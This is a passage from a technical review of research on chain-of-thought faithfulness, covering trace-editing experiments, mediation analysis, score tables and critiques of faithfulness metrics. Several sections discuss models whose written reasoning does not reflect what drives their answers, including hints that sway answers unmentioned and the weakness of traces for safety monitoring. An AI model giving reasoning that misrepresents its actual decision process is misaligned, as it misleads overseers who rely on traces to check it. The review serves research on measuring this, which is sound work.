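| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.28 / 0.05 | 0.47 / 0.08 | 0.48 / 0.23 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 0.92 / 0.68 | 0.92 / 0.34 | 0.29 / 0.21 |
| Falcon-3 7B | 0.76 / 0.54 | 0.86 / 0.46 | 0.21 / 0.15 |
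| Qwen-3 8B | 0.63 / 0.52 | 0.93 / 0.29 | 0.28 / 0.19 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.35 / 0.27 | 0.81 / 0.26 | 0.35 / 0.14 |
| Average | 0.55 / 0.34 | 0.74 / 0.27 | 0.24 / 0.14 |

The average gap is 0.21 on RiceChem, 0.48 on AVeriTeC and 0.10 on TabFact. On TabFact, the models rarely matched their own queries in the first place, so the small gap isn't a sign of greater reliance. The paper concludes that structured reasoning influences decisions but doesn't reliably determine them.

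The AVeriTeC gap is the least certain. In an appendix, F_ID averages 0.68 and F_Strong 0.48 for the same eight models with the same standard prompt, a gap of 0.20. (The RiceChem scores agree closely in both places.) The AVeriTeC instructions also require the model to base its verdict on the checklist but don't specify how the answers combine, so the model has to infer C from worked examples. It may therefore not be obvious to the model which verdict follows from an edited checklist, even when the experimenter knows there is only one correct verdict.

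### Failing to calculate and failing to rely

A model may use its checklist and still count wrongly. On RiceChem, Llama-3.1 8B matched its own checklist in only 35% of cases, although this required counting to eight at most. To remove this error, the researchers had the model pass its checklist or query to a program that calculates C. The gap then fell below 0.03 in most combinations of model and task. They conclude that much of the original gap came from difficulty with the calculation.

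That conclusion is too strong, because the program removes two things at once. The model no longer has to calculate, but it also can no longer decide from the student's answer, because it only has to copy the checklist. An experimenter could separate these two effects by giving the model the edited checklist without the student's answer. If the model then counts six true items correctly, but gives a 7 when the student's answer is present, an inability to count doesn't explain the error.

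Accuracy can fall when a decision depends entirely on unsound reasoning. When the program made the decision, average accuracy across twelve models fell from 0.59 to 0.50 on AVeriTeC and from 0.49 to 0.28 on TabFact. Many of the checklists and queries were wrong, and without the program the models had sometimes reached the right verdict anyway.

Instructions had less consistent effects. The strongest prompt was an instruction to treat the structured reasoning as "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH", even against common sense. On RiceChem, this raised F_Strong from 0.52 to 0.63 for Qwen-3 8B but lowered it from 0.27 to 0.17 for Llama-3.1 8B. Training Qwen-3 8B to prefer decisions that follow the edit worked better on RiceChem, raising F_Strong to 0.73. On AVeriTeC, the same method raised the model's accuracy from 0.63 to 0.92 without making it follow edits more often, as F_Strong stayed at about 0.3.

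### Corrective and counterfactual edits

*Breaking the Chain* edits the model's own reasoning according to whether it is correct. A corrective edit replaces wrong reasoning with the right version, and a counterfactual edit introduces an error into correct reasoning so that it implies a different decision.

In one example, Qwen-3 8B grades a student's explanation of why each further electron is harder to remove from a silicon atom. It correctly marks seven of eight checklist items true and gives a 7. When the experimenter changes one of these seven to false, the model gives a 6. The model also gives another student a 6. The paper describes the model's checklist for that student as supporting this score, but only four items are marked true. When the experimenter replaces it with the correct checklist, which has two items marked true, the model gives a 2, so it followed the corrected checklist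 after failing to follow its own.

The models generally followed counterfactual edits more often than corrective ones. The difference was clearest on RiceChem and smallest on AVeriTeC. On TabFact, some models showed no difference or the reverse. The paper concludes that models are often easier to disrupt than to correct.

A model that resists edits because it detects errors should accept true corrections and reject false changes. The result is the opposite, which seems to count against competence as the reason models resist edits.

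However, corrective edits occur only on questions where the model had misjudged something, and counterfactual edits only on questions where it had judged everything correctly. A model that misreads a student's answer when it fills in the checklist will probably misread it again when it gives the grade, so the corrected checklist conflicts with its mistaken reading. Corrections can also change more items, as in the example above, where the correction changes two and the counterfactual edit only one. For a fair comparison, an experimenter would give the model both a correct and a false checklist for every question, whatever the model had written itself.

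### The rejected mistake

*Breaking the Chain* also tests models on CRUXEval, where they trace a short computer program line by line. One program adds 1 to x, stores the result as y and returns y × 2. If x is 3, the correct trace has y = 4 and the program returns 8. The experimenter changes the trace to y = 7. The paper says a faithful model should now answer 14.

But the program and the input are still there, and they show that y is 4. A careful programmer who noticed the false line would answer 8. Among the Qwen models, the larger ones (14 and 32 billion parameters) followed such edits least. The paper takes this as evidence that capable models bypass the trace and work out the answer from the program, but it could also be evidence that they are better at spotting errors.

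There is a good argument for calling the model unfaithful. People often want structured reasoning so they can inspect and change it. If a chemistry teacher marks an item false and the grade stays the same, the checklist doesn't control the grade, and it hardly matters to the teacher whether the model had a good reason for keeping it. A trace with y = 7 above an answer of 8 also misleads the reader about where the 8 came from.

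The argument for calling it competent is that the model relies on the better of two conflicting pieces of evidence. People want this from a model that reads tool output or retrieved documents. In ordinary runs, where y = 4 in the trace, the model may well take its answer from the trace.

The dispute is partly about the purpose of editing traces. If the goal is to control the model's decisions, a rejected edit is a failure. But a rejected edit is weak evidence about whether the model uses its own traces, because a model that checks the trace and a model that ignores it both answer 8.

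To tell these two models apart, an experimenter can instead replace one sound trace with another that leads to a different acceptable answer. Suppose the question asks for any train that arrives before 16:30, and options A and B both do. The model's trace leads to A, and the experimenter replaces it with an equally correct trace that leads to B. The new trace contains no mistake to reject, so a model that relies on its trace should switch to B.

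| Model | After a false trace | After a sound trace for another acceptable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Follows any trace | gives the false answer | switches |
| Checks the trace, then uses it | keeps the right answer | switches |
| Ignores the trace | keeps the right answer | keeps its first choice |

This test is limited because a model might use its trace to settle a free choice but not to carry out a calculation. To test calculations, an experimenter can take questions that the model nearly always gets wrong without a trace and paste in sound traces with the conclusion removed. Checking a solution is often easier than finding one, so these traces can help a model that checks them but not one that ignores them.

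It also matters whether the model reports the rejection. Splicing closes the reasoning, so the model cannot object in writing, whereas GPT-4 did object when Paul and colleagues let it continue. In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) distinguish between faithful and unfaithful recoveries from errors in a trace. In an unfaithful recovery, the model reaches the right answer although the text remains invalid. Models recovered more often when the error was obvious and when the context contained more evidence for the right answer. But these factors affected faithful and unfaithful recoveries differently, so Yee and colleagues infer that different mechanisms produce them.

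### Soundness as part of faithfulness

*FACT-E* includes soundness in its definition. What it calls intra-chain faithfulness covers both the logical dependencies between steps and the correctness of their content, so a trace with a false step is unfaithful even if the model relied on it completely. The method is:

1. Cut the trace after one of its steps.
2. Have a language model write a different continuation that contains a deliberate flaw, such as a missing step or a wrong operation.
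3. Ask a language model which continuation it prefers, the original or the flawed one.
4. Repeat this with other cuts and other flaws. The faithfulness score, F, is the share of comparisons that the original wins.

A second score, C (unrelated to the function C above), measures how confident the model is that the trace leads to the right answer. The overall score is F × C.

In one of the paper's questions, triangle DEF has a right angle at E, sin D = 0.7 and EF = 7, and the task is to find DE. One trace calculates the hypotenuse DF as 10, uses the Pythagorean theorem to get the correct answer, √51, and scores 0.998. Another wrongly treats DE as the hypotenuse, answers 10 and scores 0. In the next question, the task is to raise 1 to an enormous power. One trace gives the right answer and a valid reason, but scores only 0.596 because it also includes the irrelevant remark that any number to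 the power of 0 is 1.

Models tend to approve of their own reasoning, and comparing two continuations with the same opening reduces this bias, since a model wrote both. The scores can also help to choose between several traces for one question. On 500 competition mathematics problems, GPT-4o-mini got 78.7% right with one trace per problem, 82.8% when it combined several samples, and 86.6% when *FACT-E* chose the trace. The last figure depends on both F and C, so it doesn't show how much F contributed. A version that uses less computation by checking only a few cuts per trace came first or second in 11 of 12 combinations of model and question set.

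However, the score doesn't measure reliance. Steps 2 and 3 change what the judge reads, but the model never answers the question again from the flawed trace. The proof about odd numbers would probably score high even though the answer doesn't depend on it, while the program trace that leaves "hi" in lowercase should score low despite fully determining the answer. The paper adds that a right answer with a low F is more likely due to chance or bias than to the logic, but a judge's preference between two texts can't establish what produced the answer.

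The causal language in *FACT-E* adds to the confusion. The paper uses "mediator" for the trace between question and answer in its graph of how a model answers, but for the judgement in its graph of how a model judges a trace. It also calls the planted flaws an instrumental variable, which is a term for something that affects the outcome only by changing the treatment. A standard instrumental-variable estimate divides the instrument's effect on the outcome by its effect on the treatment. *FACT-E* compares the judge's preferences with and without the flaw, which is reasonable but much simpler.

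Its graph of how a model answers also includes the model's internal knowledge, U, which covers information that isn't in the trace, as in the Canberra example. But if the model uses its knowledge of Australia to answer without going through the trace, the question affects the answer directly. The graph has no arrow for that direct effect, so it can't represent a sound trace that the model ignored.

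### Traces for the wrong maze

A trace can also help a model without describing the problem at all. In *Beyond Semantics*, Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) trained small models of about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Each training example contained a maze, a trace and a correct path. The traces recorded the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm, in lines such as "create x y cA cB", which adds a cell to the search along with its distance from the start and its estimated distance to the goal. A program can check every step of such a trace, which it can't do for ordinary prose.

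Some models trained on the right trace for each maze. Others trained on shuffled traces, so each maze came with a record of a search through a different maze. Each cell gives the percentage of correct paths, followed by the percentage of those correct paths that had a valid trace. The columns are for test mazes from three generators, and all three models trained on mazes generated by Wilson's algorithm.

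| Training traces | Wilson | Kruskal | Drunkard's walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.1 |
| Right maze | 79.9 / 97.7 | 83.2 / 97.2 | 0.0 |
| Wrong maze | 83.3 / 0 | 85.0 / 0 | 11.7 / 0 |

The models trained on shuffled traces never wrote a valid trace for the maze they were given, yet they solved about as many mazes as the models trained on unshuffled traces and far more than the model trained without traces. When the training mazes came from another generator, the models trained on shuffled traces did better than those trained on unshuffled traces on all five kinds of test maze. Stechly and colleagues also fine-tuned the pretrained Qwen3 8B in the same way and got largely consistent results.

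These are effects of training, and they don't show what happens if someone changes a trace while a model is answering. But the design implies something about mediation. Shuffling makes the traces independent of the mazes, so a model that has learned the training data well writes the same mix of traces whatever the maze:

p(c | x1) = p(c | x0).

The mediation formula multiplies this difference by the outcome for each trace, so the natural indirect effect through the text is zero. The maze must affect the path directly, perhaps through the hidden states at the trace positions. The model needs a trace to do well, but the trace's text carries no information about the maze. Pasting one maze's trace under another maze would test this, and should leave accuracy unchanged.

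It is less clear what the traces contribute instead. When the researchers shuffled only some of the traces, accuracy first fell and then rose again as the shuffled proportion approached 100%. They suggest that consistency matters more than correctness, and *Position* (2025) similarly suggests that the benefit may come from a consistent pattern in the training data.

Their evidence about models trained on the right traces is weaker. They describe the connection between valid traces and correct paths as loose, partly because the share of correct paths with valid traces fell from 87.9% on mazes of the trained length to 61.7% on somewhat harder ones. But one wrong operation makes a whole trace invalid, and the harder mazes need traces of 3,500 to 4,000 tokens, or about 750 operations. If errors occur independently, 61.7% validity means less than one error per 1,000 operations. A path could easily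 depend on a trace that contains one wrong operation.

Further training that rewarded only correct paths gives better evidence. For the models trained on the other kind of maze, it raised accuracy on that kind from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of correct paths with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The training did not reward valid traces, so the traces followed the algorithm less often as the answers improved.

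Stechly and colleagues claim only that traces need not have an interpretable meaning. They consider it unwise to rely on traces for monitoring in safety-critical settings and recommend checking the solutions independently. The warning is reasonable, but training on shuffled traces is an extreme case. Most language models first learn from ordinary text, where what comes next usually depends on what the earlier words mean.

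### Effects through wording and format

A non-zero indirect effect also doesn't show that the answer depends on the meaning of the reasoning, because the effect could come from a change in the text's layout, its length or a single word.

Suppose that the colleague's remark has two effects on the timetable trace. The model rounds, and it also sets out its steps as a numbered list instead of a sentence. The experimenter pastes four versions under x0, which has no cue. With invented numbers for the two mixed versions, the probability of B is:

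| | Sentence | Numbered list |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, 16:15 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Rounded, 16:10 | 0.22 | 0.30 |

The natural indirect effect is still 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10, but 0.08 of it comes from the list and 0.02 from the rounding. Correcting the rounding error while keeping the list would lower the probability of B only from 0.30 to 0.28, yet a reader who finds the error will think it explains the model's choice.

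A model might respond to format in this way because it learned to predict text from any feature that helped, whether or not a person would call that feature a reason. This could happen without a hidden code, and without training having rewarded the model for concealing information.

Separating the two influences requires varying format and meaning one at a time, with the other held fixed. Comparisons along a row of the table vary the format, as Lanham and colleagues did when they paraphrased traces, and comparisons down a column vary the meaning. Paraphrasing alone can mislead because the model that rewrites a trace may correct the rounding or add its own style. It helps to paraphrase c0 as well, and to use several paraphrases of each trace.

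There is good evidence that content matters in simple arithmetic. When Kang and colleagues changed both copies of a number but kept the layout the same, gpt-oss-20b always continued with the sum a reader would expect from the new number.

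## Outcome scales and tests of the measures

Whether an experimenter changes the meaning of a trace or its format, the size of the effect depends on what they record about the answer. The cue example used the probability of option B. Suppose that options A and D together always have a probability of 0.10, and C, the right answer, has the rest. The same four cells then give these effects:

| Outcome | Total effect | NDE | NIE |
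|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of B | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Log-odds of B | 2.77 | 0.98 | 0.54 |
| Accuracy, with sampled answers | −0.60 | −0.20 | −0.10 |
| Accuracy, with the most probable answer | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Change of the most probable answer | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The log-odds of B are ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of B. Using log-odds gives similar results to using probabilities here, because all four probabilities are well away from 0 and 1. The NIE is 19% of the total effect in log-odds and 17% in probabilities.

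Using only the most probable answer gives a very different result. C leads in three of the four cells and B in the fourth, so the model appears to choose B only when both the colleague and the rounding trace are present. With the cue and c0, C leads B by only 0.50 to 0.40, so a slightly stronger cue would put B ahead and move the NDE from 0 to 1.

Counting changed answers is also misleading when the model samples, because answers can differ between runs by chance. If B has a probability of 0.20, two runs under identical conditions disagree about B 32% of the time. Adding the cue while keeping c0 raises the disagreement only to 44%, so reporting 44% without the 32% baseline greatly overstates the effect.

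### Near certainty

Log-odds stretch the scale near 0 and 1, so probability and log-odds can rank the paths differently. Suppose the cue alone raises the probability of B from 0.50 to 0.90, and changing the trace as well raises it to 0.999. The first increase is larger in probability (0.40 versus 0.099), but the second is larger in log-odds (about 4.7 versus 2.2).

| Change | Probability | Log-odds |
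|---|---|---|
| Add the cue, keep c0 (direct) | +0.40 | +2.20 |
| Then replace c0 with c1 (indirect) | +0.099 | +4.71 |

The trace accounts for 20% of the total effect in probability and 68% in log-odds.

This split measures the indirect effect with the cue present, whereas Pearl's NDE and NIE both start from Y(x0, c0). So if the NDE and NIE both raise the probability on a single question, the one that is larger in probability is also larger in log-odds. Their averages over questions can still rank differently on the two scales. Suppose that on one question the cue directly raises the probability of B from 0.50 to 0.80 and the trace has no effect, while on another the trace raises it from 0.01 to 0.20 and the cue has no direct effect. The average direct effect is then larger than the average indirect effect in probability (0.15 against 0.095) but smaller in log-odds (0.69 against 1.60).

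Probability is the better scale for predicting how often a cue will produce a wrong answer. Log-odds are better for studying how influences combine inside the model, because the model computes a score for each token and then converts the scores to probabilities. But log-odds magnify differences that hardly matter in practice. A rise in probability from 0.0001 to 0.001 adds 2.30 to the log-odds, slightly more than a rise from 0.50 to 0.90, although it produces only nine more B answers in 10,000 runs. Readers need the probabilities for each question to convert between the scales, because an average probability doesn't determine an average log-odds.

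### Cancellation and unstable ratios

If a trace changes the outcome by +0.4 on one question and −0.4 on another, the average effect is zero. This happens easily when the outcome is accuracy and the cue points to the right answer on half the questions. If the outcome were instead the probability of the cued option, both effects would be positive, but effects can still cancel if some traces contain reasoning for the cued option and others contain reasoning against it.

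Averaging the absolute effects, which gives 0.4 here, keeps positive and negative effects from canceling, but sampling noise inflates the result. If each question's effect has a standard error of 0.10, the average absolute estimate will be about 0.08 even when every true effect is zero. A better summary is the variance of the estimates across questions minus the variance expected from sampling noise.

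Papers often divide the indirect effect by the total to get the share that the trace mediates. This ratio behaves badly when the total is small or the effects have opposite signs, as these invented cases without interaction show:

| NDE | NIE | Total | NIE / total |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.08 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 500% |
| −0.12 | 0.10 | −0.02 | −500% |
| 0.30 | −0.10 | 0.20 | −50% |

The direct effect differs by 0.04 between the first two rows, which could be sampling error. The third row resembles Qwen-3-32B under the metadata cue, where the indirect effect was negative even though the cue often changed the answer, and no percentage describes such a case well.

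The result also depends on whether the indirect effect is divided by the total effect before or after averaging across questions. If the indirect and total effects are 0.01 and 0.01 on one question and 0.05 and 0.50 on another, the average of the two ratios is 55%, but the ratio of the averages is 12%.

### What a result needs beside it

A sound report gives the effects themselves, the outcome scale and the baseline, along with the number of traces sampled per question, confidence intervals and the spread of effects over questions. The number of traces matters because there are two sources of error. With Q questions and K sampled traces for each, the standard error of the average effect is

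√[(σ_q² + σ_t² / K) / Q],

where σ_q is the spread of true effects across questions and σ_t is the noise from a single trace. Suppose σ_q is 0.3 and σ_t is 0.2. With 100 questions and one trace each, the standard error is 0.036. Sampling 20 traces per question lowers it only to 0.030, while using 200 questions with one trace each lowers it to 0.025. More questions therefore do more for the average, but only repeated traces show whether the questions really differ.

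Published intervals often cover only part of the variation in results. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* computes its intervals from 10,000 random resamplings of the data, but each question had a single trace, so the intervals don't include variation between traces. That variation can be large. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) ran a set of faithfulness tests three times on the same 100 questions with seven models. The results of most tests varied widely between runs because the models wrote different explanations each time.

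Results from the same model or subject area also tend to resemble each other, which makes ordinary intervals too narrow. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) give an interval of 0.611 to 0.695 for one score when they resample single traces, and 0.575 to 0.728 when they resample whole combinations of model and subject area.

### A reliance score that tracked accuracy

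A precise estimate can still measure the wrong thing. In the best-known example, Lanham and colleagues compared models of different sizes by how often each gave the same answer with and without a trace, and took a high rate as a sign of unfaithfulness. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison on three families of open models (Llama 2, FLAN-T5 and Pythia DPO). Developers have long since replaced these models, so the results are of historical interest, but the problem they revealed is general.

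The smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, gave the same answer with and without a trace on 99.6% of algebra questions because it kept choosing the same letter. It scored about 25% either way. On TruthfulQA, where the right option was always A, it scored 100% without a trace, and 26% with the options shuffled.

To correct for this, Bentham and colleagues divided the same-answer rate by N, the rate at which a model answering without a reasoning trace picks the same letter after the answer options are reshuffled. Accuracy explained almost none of the variation in the score before the correction (R² = 0.025) and most of it afterwards (R² = 0.740).

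Part of that correlation comes from the correction itself. With four options, a model that always picks A has a same-answer rate of 1 and an N of 1, so its corrected score is 1. A model that always answers correctly also has a same-answer rate of 1, but its N is 0.25 because the right answer keeps the same letter in a quarter of reshuffles. Its corrected score is therefore 4, whether or not its answers depend on its traces.

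The division can't be the whole explanation, though. R² was 0.862 when the researchers omitted it and shuffled the options differently for the runs with and without a trace. Models that are accurate both with and without a trace can change few of their answers. Llama 2 70B got 92.4% of ARC-Easy questions right without a trace and 91.8% with one, so at least 84.2% of its answers had to match, and 91.9% did.

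Bentham and colleagues caution against using this rate to measure faithfulness, and reject the inference that a more accurate model must be less faithful. The score's correlation with accuracy doesn't prove it wrong, since models may in fact rely less on traces when they don't need them. But the score can't distinguish between needing a trace and using one. Splicing in a trace that leads to a different answer is more informative, because even an accurate model will change its answer if it follows that trace.

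### Testing a measure against labels

To test a measure, researchers need cases where they already know the correct result. Human judgements are one possible source. Angdembay and colleagues used FaithCoT-Bench, for which annotators labelled traces from four models as faithful or unfaithful. They scored each measure by how often it rated an unfaithful trace as less faithful than a faithful one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

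A measure that removes one step at a time and averages the change in the answer's probability scored 0.349, well below chance. Checking only whether the answer was wrong scored 0.696, higher than every purpose-built measure except a language model prompted to judge the traces, which scored 0.771. Among traces with right answers, the average step-removal score was 0.230 for those labelled faithful and 0.405 for those labelled after-the-fact justifications. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model can recover from losing a step if it has really solved the problem, but not if it has built a justification around the answer.

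This is a serious problem for anyone who uses step removal to predict human labels, but less so for a mediation definition, because the answer may depend on a trace even if an annotator sees it as a justification. The annotators couldn't observe what had caused the answer, and 69% of the traces they labelled unfaithful ended in a wrong answer, so the labels may partly reflect whether the reasoning was sound. The reversal also appeared in traces where a hint had changed the answer without being mentioned in the text. But the splicing experiments with cues showed that such traces can carry the hint's effect, and a measure of reliance should score them highly when they do.

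*Faithfulness as Information Flow* has a similar difficulty. It ranks two models by how often they acknowledge hints, then tests whether its measures give the same order. One measure of necessity separated the models clearly but ranked them in the opposite order. That result could be correct if acknowledging a hint and relying on a trace are different properties.

### Models edited to have known reasons

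Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, avoid human labels by changing what a model believes. They build on *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022), which defines the diagnosticity of a measure as the probability that it ranks the more faithful of two explanations higher. In their version:

1. Take a question such as "Is Rihanna a singer?"
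2. Give one copy of the model the false fact that she is a researcher, and another copy that she is a lawyer. Both should answer no, for different reasons.
3. Have the measure score both explanations in the first copy. It succeeds if "she is a researcher" scores higher than "she is a lawyer".

In the main experiments, the false facts were lines in the prompt, and the explanations were prepared texts rather than the model's own. The table gives the share of successes for measures of chain of thought, first for Qwen-2.5-7B and then for Gemma-2-9B. CC-SHAP, a measure by Parcalabescu and Frank, compares how much each word of the question contributes to the answer and to the explanation.

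| Measure | Fact check | Analogy | Object counting | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | 0.752 / 0.416 | 0.501 / 0.300 | 0.468 / 0.286 | 0.490 / 0.465 |
| Filler | 0.824 / 0.280 | 0.554 / 0.551 | 0.432 / 0.266 | 0.515 / 0.470 |
| Inserted mistake | 0.493 / 0.405 | 0.580 / 0.599 | 0.579 / 0.417 | 0.440 / 0.550 |
| Paraphrase | 0.561 / 0.563 | 0.561 / 0.509 | 0.609 / 0.581 | 0.510 / 0.535 |
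| CC-SHAP | 0.559 / 0.598 | 0.318 / 0.939 | 0.539 / 0.506 | 0.490 / 0.540 |

Zaman and Srivastava conclude that all the measures often fail to beat chance. Paraphrasing did best, scoring above 0.5 in all eight cases, but the difference was significant in only five.

The highest scores are sensitive to changes in method. On the fact-checking task, Qwen's score for filler fell from 0.824 to 0.459 when the researchers edited the model's weights instead of its prompt, and to 0.475 when the model wrote its own explanations. The researchers report a correlation of 0.91 between the two editing methods on this task, but this is due to two measures of after-the-fact explanations that scored near zero under both methods. The correlation among the other six scores is about −0.4.

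Measures with continuous scores also did far better than yes-or-no versions. On the fact-checking task, the continuous version of truncation scored 0.752 and the yes-or-no version scored 0.030. Much of this gap comes from the scoring rule, which counts a tie as a failure. Yes-or-no measures often give both explanations the same verdict, and one that gave verdicts by coin flip would score 0.25 instead of 0.5. Counting ties as half a success would be fairer. But a measure that gives both explanations the same verdict in nearly every pair still can't tell them apart, which is another drawback of recording only whether the answer changes.

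The known answers aren't always certain either. If an edit worked, the model should assign a higher probability to the matching explanation than to the other one. This was true of nearly all pairs in the fact-checking task but of fewer than half in the analogy task, where the edits contradicted famous facts about capital cities. The 0.939 for CC-SHAP comes from the analogy task.

Even with perfect edits, the benchmark tests whether a measure can detect agreement between an explanation and the model's beliefs, which a measure of reliance need not do. "Rihanna is a lawyer" supports the answer "no" as well as "Rihanna is a researcher" does, and a model might rely equally on either statement once it is in the context. A valid measure of reliance could then score about 0.5 on the benchmark.

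Testing splicing requires a different kind of known case, such as a system built to have particular effects. Suppose a program takes its answer from the trace in 70% of runs and from the question in the rest. If x1 and c1 always point to B, and x0 and c0 always point to C, the NIE should be 0.70 and the NDE 0.30. Estimates far from these values would reveal a fault in the procedure, such as a reused random seed.

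### Self-consistency or faithfulness

Parcalabescu and Frank doubt that any test of this general kind measures faithfulness. They argue that a faithful explanation has to match the process that produced the answer, but the tests only change a model's input and compare its outputs. A model could produce an answer and a consistent explanation through separate internal processes that don't share parameters. In their view, the tests therefore measure self-consistency, which is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

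They support this by running eight existing tests and CC-SHAP on 11 models and five tasks. On e-SNLI, a set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, between 1% and 65% of Llama 2 7B's explanations passed, depending on the test. GPT-2 scored 0% on the truncation, filler and inserted-mistake tests, and 100% on the paraphrasing test.

GPT-2 hardly ever changed its answer. Three of these tests count an unchanged answer as unfaithful, while the paraphrasing test counts it as faithful, which explains GPT-2's results without any theory about its internals. Such disagreement shows that the tests have different criteria. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) traces these differences to choices that the concept of faithfulness leaves open.

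Parcalabescu and Frank's main argument is strongest for explanations written after the answer. When the trace comes first, and changing it while holding the question fixed changes the answer, the answer causally depends on the trace. *Breaking the Chain* likewise treats self-consistency and reliance as separate properties. But Parcalabescu and Frank are right that this dependence doesn't show that the trace describes the internal calculation.

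Some researchers accept the limit and define faithfulness by behaviour. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) checks whether a model correctly states what it would answer if it lost or gained an input such as an image, and makes no claim about internal computation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) requires an explanation to help an observer predict the model's answers to related questions. Such predictive help is useful to a supervisor, but it differs from mediation, since a trace can help predict an answer without affecting it, and vice versa.

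Other measures use the model's internals. *NeuroFaith* (2025) scores an explanation by the share of its concepts that matter to the model's internal processing, so the score is only as good as the method that identifies those concepts. CC-SHAP is also open to the objection, as its inventors acknowledge, because the question could influence the answer and the explanation in similar ways even if neither affected the other. They add that even full access to a model's internals would not settle how far the parameters behind the answer and the explanation may differ before the explanation stops being faithful.
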